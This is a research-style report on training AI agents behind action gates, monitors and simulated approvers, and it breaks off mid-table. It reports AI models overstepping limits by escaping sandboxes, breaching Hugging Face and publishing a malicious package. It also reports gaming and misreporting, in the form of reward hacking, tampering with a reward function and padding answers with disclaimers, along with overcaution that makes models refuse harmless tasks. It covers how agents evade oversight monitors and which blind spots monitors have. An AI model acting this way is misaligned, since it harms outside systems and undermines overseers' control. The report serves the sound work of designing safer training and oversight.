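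A rising rate of workarounds during training is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because OpenAI had no matching run in which workarounds earned no reward. Models that become more capable will find more workarounds even if they are no more inclined to look for them. There is better evidence that training reinforced particular workarounds, since OpenAI traced the reward in individual cases.

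The outside review is little help on this point. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at that period. Apollo Research, another evaluator, may provide more evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes an agreement from November 2026 under which a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. The claims it will assess include one that training did not incentivise subversion.

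### Anthropic's experiment with hackable environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments with known opportunities for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Models had already exploited some of them in actual training runs, and reviewers had found the others exploitable.

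The researchers then placed the model in simulated scenarios, some based on that summer's incidents, with another language model generating all the tool results. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated internal and external systems. It would tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Neither the model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved as much in the same cybersecurity scenarios.

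The comparison includes the same model before and after training, so this is fairly good evidence that rewarding hacks can make a model more willing to cross boundaries in general. But the post describes the difference without giving rates, and training only on hackable environments is much worse than normal training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tried to reproduce a related Anthropic result with open-source training software. In the original, models that discovered reward hacks in coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests.

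Anthropic's ordinary training had such problems too, on a smaller scale. In February 2026 its staff discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and returned those to use only after repairs. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

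### Incidents without a clear training cause

Anthropic's own incidents fit the reinforcement account less well. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth case. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured environment had left the connection open, so there was no gate to defeat. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

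Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to operational failures. It revised this in a longer alignment assessment, which found that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and would take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

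The researchers searched the company's training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Some attempts from reinforcement learning contained such reasoning, but it didn't become more common during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. OpenAI did see probing and cheating become more common, though the two companies were measuring different behaviours. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for unexpected internet access and found no further incidents as serious as these four. This search would miss an agent that got round a restriction without reaching the internet.

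### Changes to training after the incidents

Both companies have since changed how they reward models and how they contain them. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to use in them. In evaluations, the classifier blocks attempts to probe or escape the environment before the tool call runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the training version "to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring". It doesn't explain the modification or report testing it, but the change shows that the company takes the risk of reinforcing concealment seriously enough to change the classifier because of it.

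OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. It also described changes to reward models, which score behaviour during training, to discourage unsafe actions and the exploitation of graders or oversight. OpenAI made monitoring compulsory when its most capable models use tools in training. This monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the models it covers.

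In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main proposals on grading, which are that trainers should clean up tasks so that reward hacks earn nothing, graders should penalise attempts to exploit the environment, and automated graders should not see the model's reasoning.

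Penalising exploits runs into the detection problem above, because the penalty applies only to exploits the grader recognises. Hiding the model's reasoning from graders helps preserve it as evidence. If penalties never depend on the reasoning, training is less likely to remove admissions of cheating from it, and a separate monitor can continue to read it. However, training can still reward actions that look innocent to the grader.

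Companies have accidentally broken this rule. Anthropic found that a fraction of its runs had trained on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that some of its graders had scored it. OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitoring was unlikely to be substantial. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. This is mildly reassuring about accidental exposure, but deliberately penalising bad thoughts might have a larger effect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports a wider worry among researchers that changes in training could make reasoning harder to monitor.

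Trainers can address the problem earlier by designing tasks that remove the reward for a workaround or the need for one. Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution before they run it. The same check would be useful behind an action gate, because if the only way to pass a task is to run a command that the gate blocks, every honest attempt earns 0 and any workaround gets a large advantage. A trainer could look for such tasks by running a known solution through the gate, or could give full marks to an agent that stops and reports the block.

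OpenAI's October changes concerned containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluation, which the company tested by having its strongest models attack them. The models found escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program from the physical one), new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that frontier training should take place without live internet access. Stronger containment leaves fewer workarounds for the agent to find, and so fewer for training to reinforce, but it doesn't change how the trainer scores the ones that remain.

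### Newer models and tests of monitors

Anthropic recreated the situation behind its most serious incident in a simulated test where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behavior on a real network is hard to predict.

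Training may account for some of the improvement. Anthropic found that adding more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. If so, reinforcement learning can teach an agent to keep within limits when the reward covers that behaviour directly. The older Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when the researchers added clues to its transcript that nobody had authorised it.

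Instructions can have a large effect even without further training. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI reran its cybersecurity tasks with the harness and system prompt of its coding product, which include instructions to stay within bounds. The model's tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its level under the plain research prompt.

Blocking monitors also did well when the companies tried them on recordings of the incidents:

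| Monitor | Result on recorded incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's new live blocking monitors | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifiers | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Anthropic's offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5 |
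| OpenAI's auto-review, a model that checks tool calls needing extra permissions | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested |

The offline monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its environment as simulated. This case supports the design of auto mode's classifier, which never sees the agent's explanations.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI also replayed the July incident through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a live case in September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing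 the alert three minutes later. The alert came after the boundary had failed, so it limited the damage but did not prevent the breach.

Replays probably overstate how well a monitor would work as a gate in training. The agents in the recordings had never lost reward because of these monitors, so they had no opportunity to learn what the monitors miss. An agent could learn this by training behind a monitor for thousands of updates. Neither company has published detection rates before and after such training.

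## What does an over-restrictive gate cost in capability?

An over-restrictive gate can make training tasks unsolvable, keep the agent from learning skills that need the blocked commands, and spoil attempts that would otherwise have passed.

Suppose a task needs a Python library that the sandbox lacks, and the gate blocks installing it with `pip install`. If there is no other legitimate way to get the library, every honest attempt fails and the group of attempts adds nothing to the update. If 10% of Amazon's 3.1 million episodes went to tasks like this (an invented share), the trainer would waste 310,000 episodes.

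Lost skills are harder to notice. A gate might block `gdb`, a debugger that can pause a running program and inspect or change its memory. The agent can often still find bugs by adding print statements, so its training score may look normal. But it gets no practice with a debugger, which it may need later for bugs that print statements don't reveal.

### Why blocked skills go unlearned

The policy-gradient update adds up a contribution from every command that the model generated. For a particular command $a$, that contribution is

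$$\frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}_a}\hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid c_i)$$

where $\mathcal{I}_a$ is the set of attempts that include the command and $c_i$ is the context in which attempt $i$ used it. If a mask removes the command before sampling, the set is empty and the contribution is zero. If the gate blocks the command afterwards and every attempt that proposes it fails, each of those attempts has a reward of 0 and an advantage of

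$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{0-\bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\delta}\le 0$$

because the average of rewards that are 0 or 1 can't be negative. This contribution can make the command less likely or leave it alone, but it can't make it more likely. Updates from other commands may still shift its probability, though not because of anything the command achieved.

An agent can also propose `gdb`, be denied, and still pass by using print statements. That attempt may have a positive advantage, so the agent may become more likely to propose `gdb`. But it doesn't learn to use the debugger, because it never sees the debugger's output in training and can't practice choosing the next step from it. A pretrained model may use `gdb` fairly well from what it has read, but its mistakes with `gdb` are never corrected through reward.

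A gate can do similar damage without blocking every success. If 5% of attempts at a hard task would pass, about 34% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one pass. If false blocks reduce the pass rate to 0.5%, only about 4% of groups do, and the model learns nothing from the rest.

### How false blocks add up

If a gate wrongly blocks a fraction $f$ of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block among $n$ harmless actions is

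$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If errors are independent, auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% means that 55% of episodes with 200 harmless actions would have at least one false block. At 8.5%, the rate for the classifier's first stage alone, only about one such episode in 52 million would have none. To keep the share of episodes with a false block down to 5%, a gate could wrongly block only about one in 3,900 harmless actions.

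A false block doesn't ruin the attempt if the agent reads the denial and finds another way. If it recovers from each false block with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of them does lasting damage is

$$1-\big(1-f(1-q)\big)^n$$

For 200 actions, this gives:

| Chance of recovering from each false block | Episodes harmed at a 0.4% rate | Episodes harmed at an 8.5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | Almost all |
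| 50% | 33% | Almost all |
| 90% | 8% | 82% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 16% |

Recovering from false blocks also takes time. At the 8.5% rate, an episode has 17 false blocks on average, and if the agent needs two extra commands to recover from each, that adds 34 commands. Auto mode's limit of 20 denials would end about a quarter of these episodes, even without counting its limit on consecutive denials.

Real errors are probably not independent, since a gate that misclassifies a command once is likely to do so again. If a gate made no mistakes on 98% of tasks but wrongly blocked 20% of the actions on the other 2%, the average rate would still be 0.4%, but false blocks would affect only 2% of episodes instead of 55%. Those episodes would get about 40 false blocks each, and retrying wouldn't help much if the task needed a command that the gate kept blocking. A trainer should therefore measure false blocks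 by task as well as by action.

False blocks also add noise to the reward. Consider the 0.4% gate with an agent that recovers 90% of the time. If the agent would pass 60% of tasks without the gate, the gate causes about 10% of its failures. If the agent would pass 95%, the gate causes about 59%, because the agent makes so few mistakes of its own. The update discourages the commands in a failed run whether the agent or the gate caused the failure. As the agent improves, the gate's errors account for more of the negative signal, so a false-block rate that is tolerable early in training may be too high later.

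### When shields help learning and when they hinder it

In small control problems, restriction has often made learning faster. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated drone delivering a package while avoiding buildings and a second drone. The shield's model assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed, and it learned the task much faster than the unshielded one because the shield handled the hard part, avoiding the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward.

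Another demonstration in the same article shows that a shield can be too strict. The drone flies alone, and at each move there is a 5% chance that wind pushes it off course. The researchers compared an unshielded agent with agents whose shields limited the risk of a crash over the next 20 steps to 0%, 3% or 5%. The unshielded agent learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. The agents with 3% and 5% limits also flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them, while the agent with a 0% limit had to fly all the way round. The agents with 3% and 5% limits learned faster and earned higher rewards than both the unshielded agent and the one with the strictest shield.

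Some of the advantages of shielding in these experiments don't carry over to coding agents. The drone loses reward when it crashes, so a shield that prevents crashes also raises its score. If a coding agent's grader checks only the patch, it doesn't penalize damage elsewhere, so preventing that damage raises the score less.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' grid-world experiments, whenever the shield corrected an unsafe choice, the agent also updated its estimates for at least two actions, and for up to four if it had submitted a ranked list of three. Part of the faster learning may therefore come from these extra updates rather than from having fewer options. Language-model training normally has no equivalent, since every command in an attempt shares one advantage.

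Their Atari shield restricted the agent without changing its score. It made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing early with no rescued divers on board. A good player would probably follow both rules anyway, which may be why the score didn't change. On their larger grid, though, most of the shielded agents settled on a worse path than the best one available. A restriction lowers performance mainly when it removes actions that the best policy needs.

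### Task success with and without guardrails

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* found no loss of task success when it tested language-model agents with gates, but these gates were not over-restrictive. They enforced rules already in each benchmark's policy. For example, when an airline customer requests a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the correct response is to refuse, so a gate that blocks the refund doesn't remove anything a correct solution needs. Every agent also had the full policy in its prompt, so it could avoid many blocks by following it.

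The samples were also small. The airline benchmark has 50 tasks, so GPT-5's improvement there was one extra task and GPT-4o's was six. The researchers acknowledge that tests of this size may detect only large effects. A loss of a few percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

Stricter gates have reduced capability much more. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, read-only permissions cut success on ordinary tasks by about three-quarters. In Mou and colleagues' tests, an agent completed far fewer tasks with the guard that raised more false alarms, though that guard's less useful explanations may account for part of the gap.

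These agents had already finished training, so the results measure how much capability an agent loses immediately when it has fewer options, but not how much it loses by never learning certain skills. Training with the gate in place could reduce the immediate loss by teaching the agent to recover from denials, but could also cause it to learn fewer skills.

### Avoidance that spreads to harmless tasks

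Training an agent against blocked commands can also make it avoid similar commands that the gate would allow. Chat models have a related problem. After being trained to refuse harmful requests, some also refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

A simplified model shows how this could happen with shell commands. Suppose the probability that an agent deletes a folder in project $k$ is

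$$P(\text{delete}\mid k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w+u_k)}}$$

where the weight $w$ applies to every project and $u_k$ applies to only one. Both weights start at 0, so the agent deletes the folder half the time. In project A, the gate blocks the deletion and the trainer penalises it until the probability falls to 5%. This requires $w+u_A$ to fall to −2.94. Both weights have the same gradient, so each falls by 1.47. In project B, where the deletion is harmless and useful, $u_B$ hasn't changed, but $w$ has. The probability there falls from 50% to 19%, although the agent never trained on project B.

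A real model may share more or less between situations than this one does, and the size of the effect in agentic training is uncertain. If the training tasks also include projects like B, where deleting the folder helps the agent pass, the reward will push $u_B$ up and offset the loss. A trainer who gates a command should therefore include some tasks that require using it in permitted ways, and measure how often the agent completes them before and after training. Overall task success could hide the problem, because an agent may pass most tasks without deleting a folder.

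### Gates that allow more risk

The simplest remedy for over-restriction is to raise the gate's risk threshold, but this leads to more accidents. In the windy-drone demonstration, crashes became more frequent as the threshold rose. The second stage of auto mode's classifier involves a similar tradeoff. In an episode with 200 harmless actions, it reduces the average number of false blocks from 17 to 0.8, but it also lets more overeager actions through. Those extra actions may be acceptable in a disposable sandbox but not on a machine that holds someone's only copy of their work.

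A gate can instead track the risk the agent has already taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this a permissive policy. In the four-step process described earlier, a permissive policy allows the risky action only once, which keeps the total risk at 10% instead of about 34%. But such policies are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, because they count past risks even when nothing went wrong. For a coding agent, a rough equivalent would be to allow a few unlisted commands per episode and then require approval.

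A gate that replaces actions rather than refusing them can preserve more of the agent's capability by choosing a substitute close to the agent's own choice. For instance, moving a folder to the trash instead of deleting it usually lets the agent carry on with its plan, but the folder still takes up disk space.

### Widening the list during training

A trainer can also start with a short allowlist and add commands later. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests relaxing a shield as the agent becomes more proficient and tightening it if the agent approaches unsafe situations. This makes sense for a drone, since learning to fly well includes learning not to crash, but a more skilled coding agent isn't necessarily more careful. In one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face incident, the agent probed the infrastructure more often as training went on. Trainers should therefore decide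 whether to add a command by looking at how the agent behaves with risky commands, not at its task score.

Changing the gate also weakens the mathematical case for gated training, because the proof that ordinary learning algorithms still converge behind a shield assumes that its restrictions don't change over time. A trainer can partly satisfy this assumption by widening the allowlist in stages and keeping it fixed within each stage, which also ensures that all attempts in a group face the same rules.

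The agent may not try a newly permitted command if earlier training taught it to avoid that command. If it proposes the command in only one attempt in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will include it, and the update can reinforce the command only when an attempt that includes it passes. The trainer could announce the new permission in the prompt or add demonstrations of the command in use. Both take extra work, and an agent that learns to rely on the announcement may not use the command without it.

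### Auditing blocked commands

To find out which commands an agent needs, a trainer can record every block and ask reviewers whether each block in a random sample was a mistake. Reviewers couldn't read them all, because at auto mode's rate, 3.1 million episodes of 200 harmless actions each would produce about 2.5 million false blocks. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share of mistakes to within about 5 percentage points. Sorting the sample by rule and by task would show which rules cause the most mistaken blocks.

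An audit like this misses commands that the agent has stopped proposing. If training has already taught the agent to avoid `gdb`, the record shows no new blocks and the rule appears harmless. The trainer should therefore audit early, or test a copy of the agent from before gated training.

Running the same tasks with the gate on and off and comparing the pass rates measures the lost capability more directly. The ungated runs need a sandbox that contains any damage, so the comparison is easiest for the commands that least need a gate. Reviewers also need to look at correct blocks, because the mistaken ones mostly give reasons to loosen the rules.

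### Substitutes for forbidden tools

A trainer can replace a dangerous tool with a safe imitation. An offline copy of common Python libraries would let `pip install` work without internet access, and a fake mail server would let the agent practise sending email. Somebody has to build these substitutes and keep them up to date. The agent also can't practise anything they leave out, and it may learn to exploit flaws that the real tools don't have.

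OpenAI has tried this on a very large scale by replacing the live internet with an offline collection of saved web content for frontier training. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says its models can still learn to browse, search and use applications offline. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, neither training nor most evaluation needs the live internet. The restriction will stay until the company's safeguards justify broader access.

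Others have argued that isolation would make research harder. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who objected that separating data centres from the internet would in effect require research teams to work inside them. He wasn't convinced that the security benefits would justify this burden if only one company did it. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that training runs need access to many resources and tools, while thousands of researchers constantly create and change the environments.

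Adler's objection applies mainly to physical separation. OpenAI instead describes using sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers to cut its training cluster off from the internet. That should avoid the need to move researchers into data centres. But OpenAI said in August that its stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November that its safety requirements slow the release of models. These statements cover much more than the loss of live web access, so they don't show the effect of the offline web alone.

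They also concern time and money, not what the models can do. The main evidence on capability is OpenAI's own assurance, and UNN notes that nobody yet knows how the offline approach will compare with free access to the web. The loss is probably small for searching and reading, since saved pages can support both. It could be larger for tasks such as booking a ticket, where a saved page is useless unless someone builds a working imitation of the booking system. Testing finished models on live websites, with the owners' consent, would show which skills are missing without giving models live access during training.

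## Can an agent learn when to ask permission from a simulated approver?

An agent can learn to ask permission if something answers its requests during training. People can't answer millions of requests, so trainers use a simulated approver, a program or language model that replies in a person's place. Agents have learned to ask this way in artificial tool environments. Whether they ask at the right times depends on how well the approver distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones and how the trainer scores what happens after the reply.

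### Asking as an action

The trainer lets the agent ask permission as one of its actions. Instead of running `rm -rf build` right away, the agent can ask first. The harness pauses the episode, passes the request to the approver and adds the reply to the agent's context. The trainer leaves the reply out of the loss, as it does with any other tool result, but the model wrote the question, so training can make the model more or less likely to ask.

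Some deployed agents already ask permission before certain actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards for Operator, an agent that controls a computer through its screen. For a later version built on the o3 model, OpenAI lists confirmation before a transaction as protection against the agent's own mistakes.

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, distinguishes requests for permission, such as "May I permanently delete this file?", from requests for information, such as "Which of the two final\_report.pdf files do you mean?" A yes would answer only the first question. Pochampally gave already trained models simulated tools and answered their questions with a fixed approval. The models acted after 97.5% of simple permission questions, 65% of questions that offered an alternative and 33% of questions about timing. An approver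 that can say only yes or no therefore gives an agent little practice with the more complicated questions it may ask in deployment.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) uses a richer simulated approver to evaluate agents. Fixed rules determine whether the simulated user approves, declines or defers. A language model only words the reply, so it can't grant permission against the rules.

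The designer also has to decide how much to penalize each question. *UserRL* (2025), a collection of training environments with simulated users, sets the penalty per step to zero by default, so the agent isn't penalized for asking. In *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), the simulated user assigns a penalty level to every answer and reserves the highest level for refusals.

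### Learning from human blocks

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee an agent learning to play three Atari games. The agent didn't ask permission. The person watched every frame and replaced any action that would cause a "catastrophe" with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers defined the catastrophes as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

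After about 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker took over. It had learned from the person's decisions which actions to block, and it supervised the agent for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, while those with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including one previously rewarded for causing them. A comparison agent that received penalties but no blocks never stopped causing catastrophes. The blocked agent in Pong also kept attempting them, in about 1% of episodes, because continued training made it partly forget what it had learned. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always take its top-ranked action.

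Oversight worked less well in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level, where it could earn more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it, a tactic the Blocker didn't recognise. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

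The method also needs a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. If the agent had already known how to avoid most catastrophes, $\rho$ would have been about 100,000 and the labelling would have taken 110 days.

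A coding agent is closer to the second case, because a pretrained model rarely proposes anything dangerous. As a made-up example, if one command in 10,000 were dangerous and a person needed five seconds to judge each command, collecting 120 dangerous examples would take about 69 days of nonstop work.

Saunders and colleagues suggest calling on the person only when the agent gets near danger or reaches an unfamiliar situation. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, an agent with a mentor must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary learner could learn in a setting with no catastrophic risk, the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while its rate of asking falls towards zero.

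In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a 2025 follow-up, the agent acts if the current state is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks for help. For a shell agent, the hard part is measuring closeness. The command `rm -rf build/*` reads the same whether `build` is an ordinary folder or a link to a shared one, so the comparison has to include the state of the machine as well as the text of the command.

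Robotics researchers have since automated more of the supervision. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second agent learns when to intervene and what the robot should do instead, with a person as backup.

### How closely people review requests

The overseers in *Trial without Error* were two of its authors, who knew what to look for. Ordinary users seem to pay much less attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This doesn't prove that they are careless with permission prompts, since most of those are probably for harmless commands.

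Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experiment changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier, which never reads the agent's explanations, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

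The study may make people look worse than they are, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and because they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The post also gives no false-refusal rate for either side in this test, which matters because a gate that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published these figures in the post that announced auto mode as the default. They favour its own product and support a change that lets users run its models for longer without interruption.

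Other researchers report signs of the same habit, but not how strong it is. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 47.7% believed that they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the second figure is probably too low because it is self-reported. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, hypothesizes that people review less closely as requests accumulate in a session, and leaves testing this to later work. Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with that hypothesis.

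### When asking pays

These catch rates matter in training because an agent gains from asking only if the approver's answer is informative. Suppose an action is harmful with probability $q$. Running it is worth 1 if it is harmless and $1-L$ if it is harmful, where $L$ is the loss, and a refused action is worth 0. The approver refuses a share $r$ of harmful requests and a share $f$ of safe ones, and each question costs $c$. The two options are then worth

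$$V_{\text{act}} = 1 - qL$$

$$V_{\text{ask}} = q(1-r)(1-L) + (1-q)(1-f) - c$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that asking pays when

$$q\,r\,(L-1) > (1-q)\,f + c$$

The left side is the net loss that correct refusals prevent, and the right side is the value of the safe work that mistaken refusals stop, plus the loss from asking.

With the invented values $q = 0.02$, $L = 10$, $f = 0.01$ and $c = 0.05$, the right side is 0.0598. At the testers' catch rate, $r = 0.136$, the left side is 0.024, so the agent does better by acting without asking. At the classifier's rate, $r = 0.89$, the left side is 0.160, so the agent does better by asking. The break-even catch rate is about 33%.

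The agent can also drop the action, which is worth 0. Keeping the other numbers fixed and varying the chance of harm gives three ranges for each approver:

| Approver's catch rate | Acting is best | Asking is best | Dropping the action is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | Below 4.9% chance of harm | 4.9% to 10.7% | Above 10.7% |
| 89% | Below 0.7% | 0.7% to 47% | Above 47% |

An agent trained with the weaker approver would therefore learn to ask in only a narrow range of cases. At a catch rate of 5%, that range disappears, because either acting or dropping the action is always better than asking. If the simulated approver also became less attentive during a session, the agent could learn to stop asking late in the session.

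This assumes that the agent incurs the loss from a harmful action even when the approver allowed it. A trainer might instead treat approval as an excuse and remove the loss from approved actions. With $r = 0.136$, asking about an action that has a 50% chance of harm would then be worth 0.88, compared with 0 for dropping it. The agent would learn to propose dangerous actions, and the approver would allow 86% of the harmful ones.

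An agent therefore learns poorly from a simulator that copies how people click. It is probably better to train with an approver whose decisions follow the real permissions for each task, and to use the human data to test how much harm the same agent does when the approver agrees to nearly everything.

### Rewarding the question itself

Sha and colleagues, whose simulated user answered yes or no at random, avoided the problem by rewarding the agent for asking rather than for the consequences. With a random answer, $r$ and $f$ are both 0.5, and the value of asking becomes

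$$V_{\text{ask}} = \tfrac{1}{2}V_{\text{act}} - c$$

This is always worse than either acting or dropping the action, so an agent that learned only from consequences would never ask. Sha and colleagues instead labelled each user request as benign, malicious or sensitive. The agent had to carry out benign requests without asking, refuse malicious ones, and ask about sensitive ones. For sensitive requests, the reward was

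$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,C \wedge \big((y=1 \wedge A) \vee (y=0 \wedge \neg A)\big)\big]$$

Here $C$ means the agent asked, $y$ is the answer (1 for yes), and $A$ means the agent then acted. An agent that obeys gets the same reward whether the answer is yes or no.

The training data came from 20,000 user prompts and 5,000 tool outputs generated by a DeepSeek model. The table shows scores for two model sizes. BFCL-Live is a public test of ordinary function calling. The researchers built the other two tests.

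| Model and training | Sensitive requests | BFCL-Live | Own test of benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, no safety training | 0 | 75.2 | 56.0 |
| Trained on user threats | 98.9 | 54.7 | 97.0 |
| Trained on user and tool threats | 97.3 | 54.7 | 92.5 |
| 14 billion parameters, no safety training | 0 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Trained on user threats | 99.7 | 32.2 | 92.5 |
| Trained on user and tool threats | 86.2 | 42.2 | 94.6 |

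The agents clearly learned to ask. With a protective prompt but no training, they scored only 25.4 and 40.6 on the sensitive requests. But training also lowered scores on BFCL-Live by 20 to 43 points, although Sha and colleagues say that general performance doesn't fall significantly. Unnecessary questions or skills lost during training could explain some of this drop. The gains on benign tasks were measured on a test that the researchers built, which may resemble the training data more closely than BFCL-Live does.

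This evidence comes from real reinforcement learning of language-model agents, but the tools were artificial and the requests had already been sorted into categories. The agent learned to recognise the category "sensitive". It could not learn from the approver which requests are dangerous, because the approver didn't have that information either.

### Learning to refuse

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to choose between acting and dropping the task, with no approver. In its system, MOSAIC, refusing is an action like any tool call, except that it ends the episode and includes a reason. The agent can also write an explicit safety check before acting, and it learns when this is worth doing.

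The reward comes mainly from a language model that compares attempts in pairs. For each task, the trainer samples four attempts, and the judge decides which of each pair is safer and more appropriate. An attempt's score is its number of wins, with half a point for a tie:

$$R_{\text{judge}}(\tau_i) = \sum_{j \ne i} P(\tau_i, \tau_j), \qquad P \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

The full reward also includes up to 2 points for correct formatting and a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens. Comparing pairs helps separate attempts with similar endings. For example, an agent that refuses a malicious instruction immediately should beat one that follows it for several steps and then stops. If the judge ranks the four attempts without ties, they score 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 before the other reward terms are included. One drawback is that the least harmful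 attempt gets +1.34 even if all four did damage.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three models on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of about 2,000 simulated tasks, and tested them on other benchmarks. Each cell shows the result before and after training:

| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Refused benign tasks | Completed benign tasks on ASB | Direct injection attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
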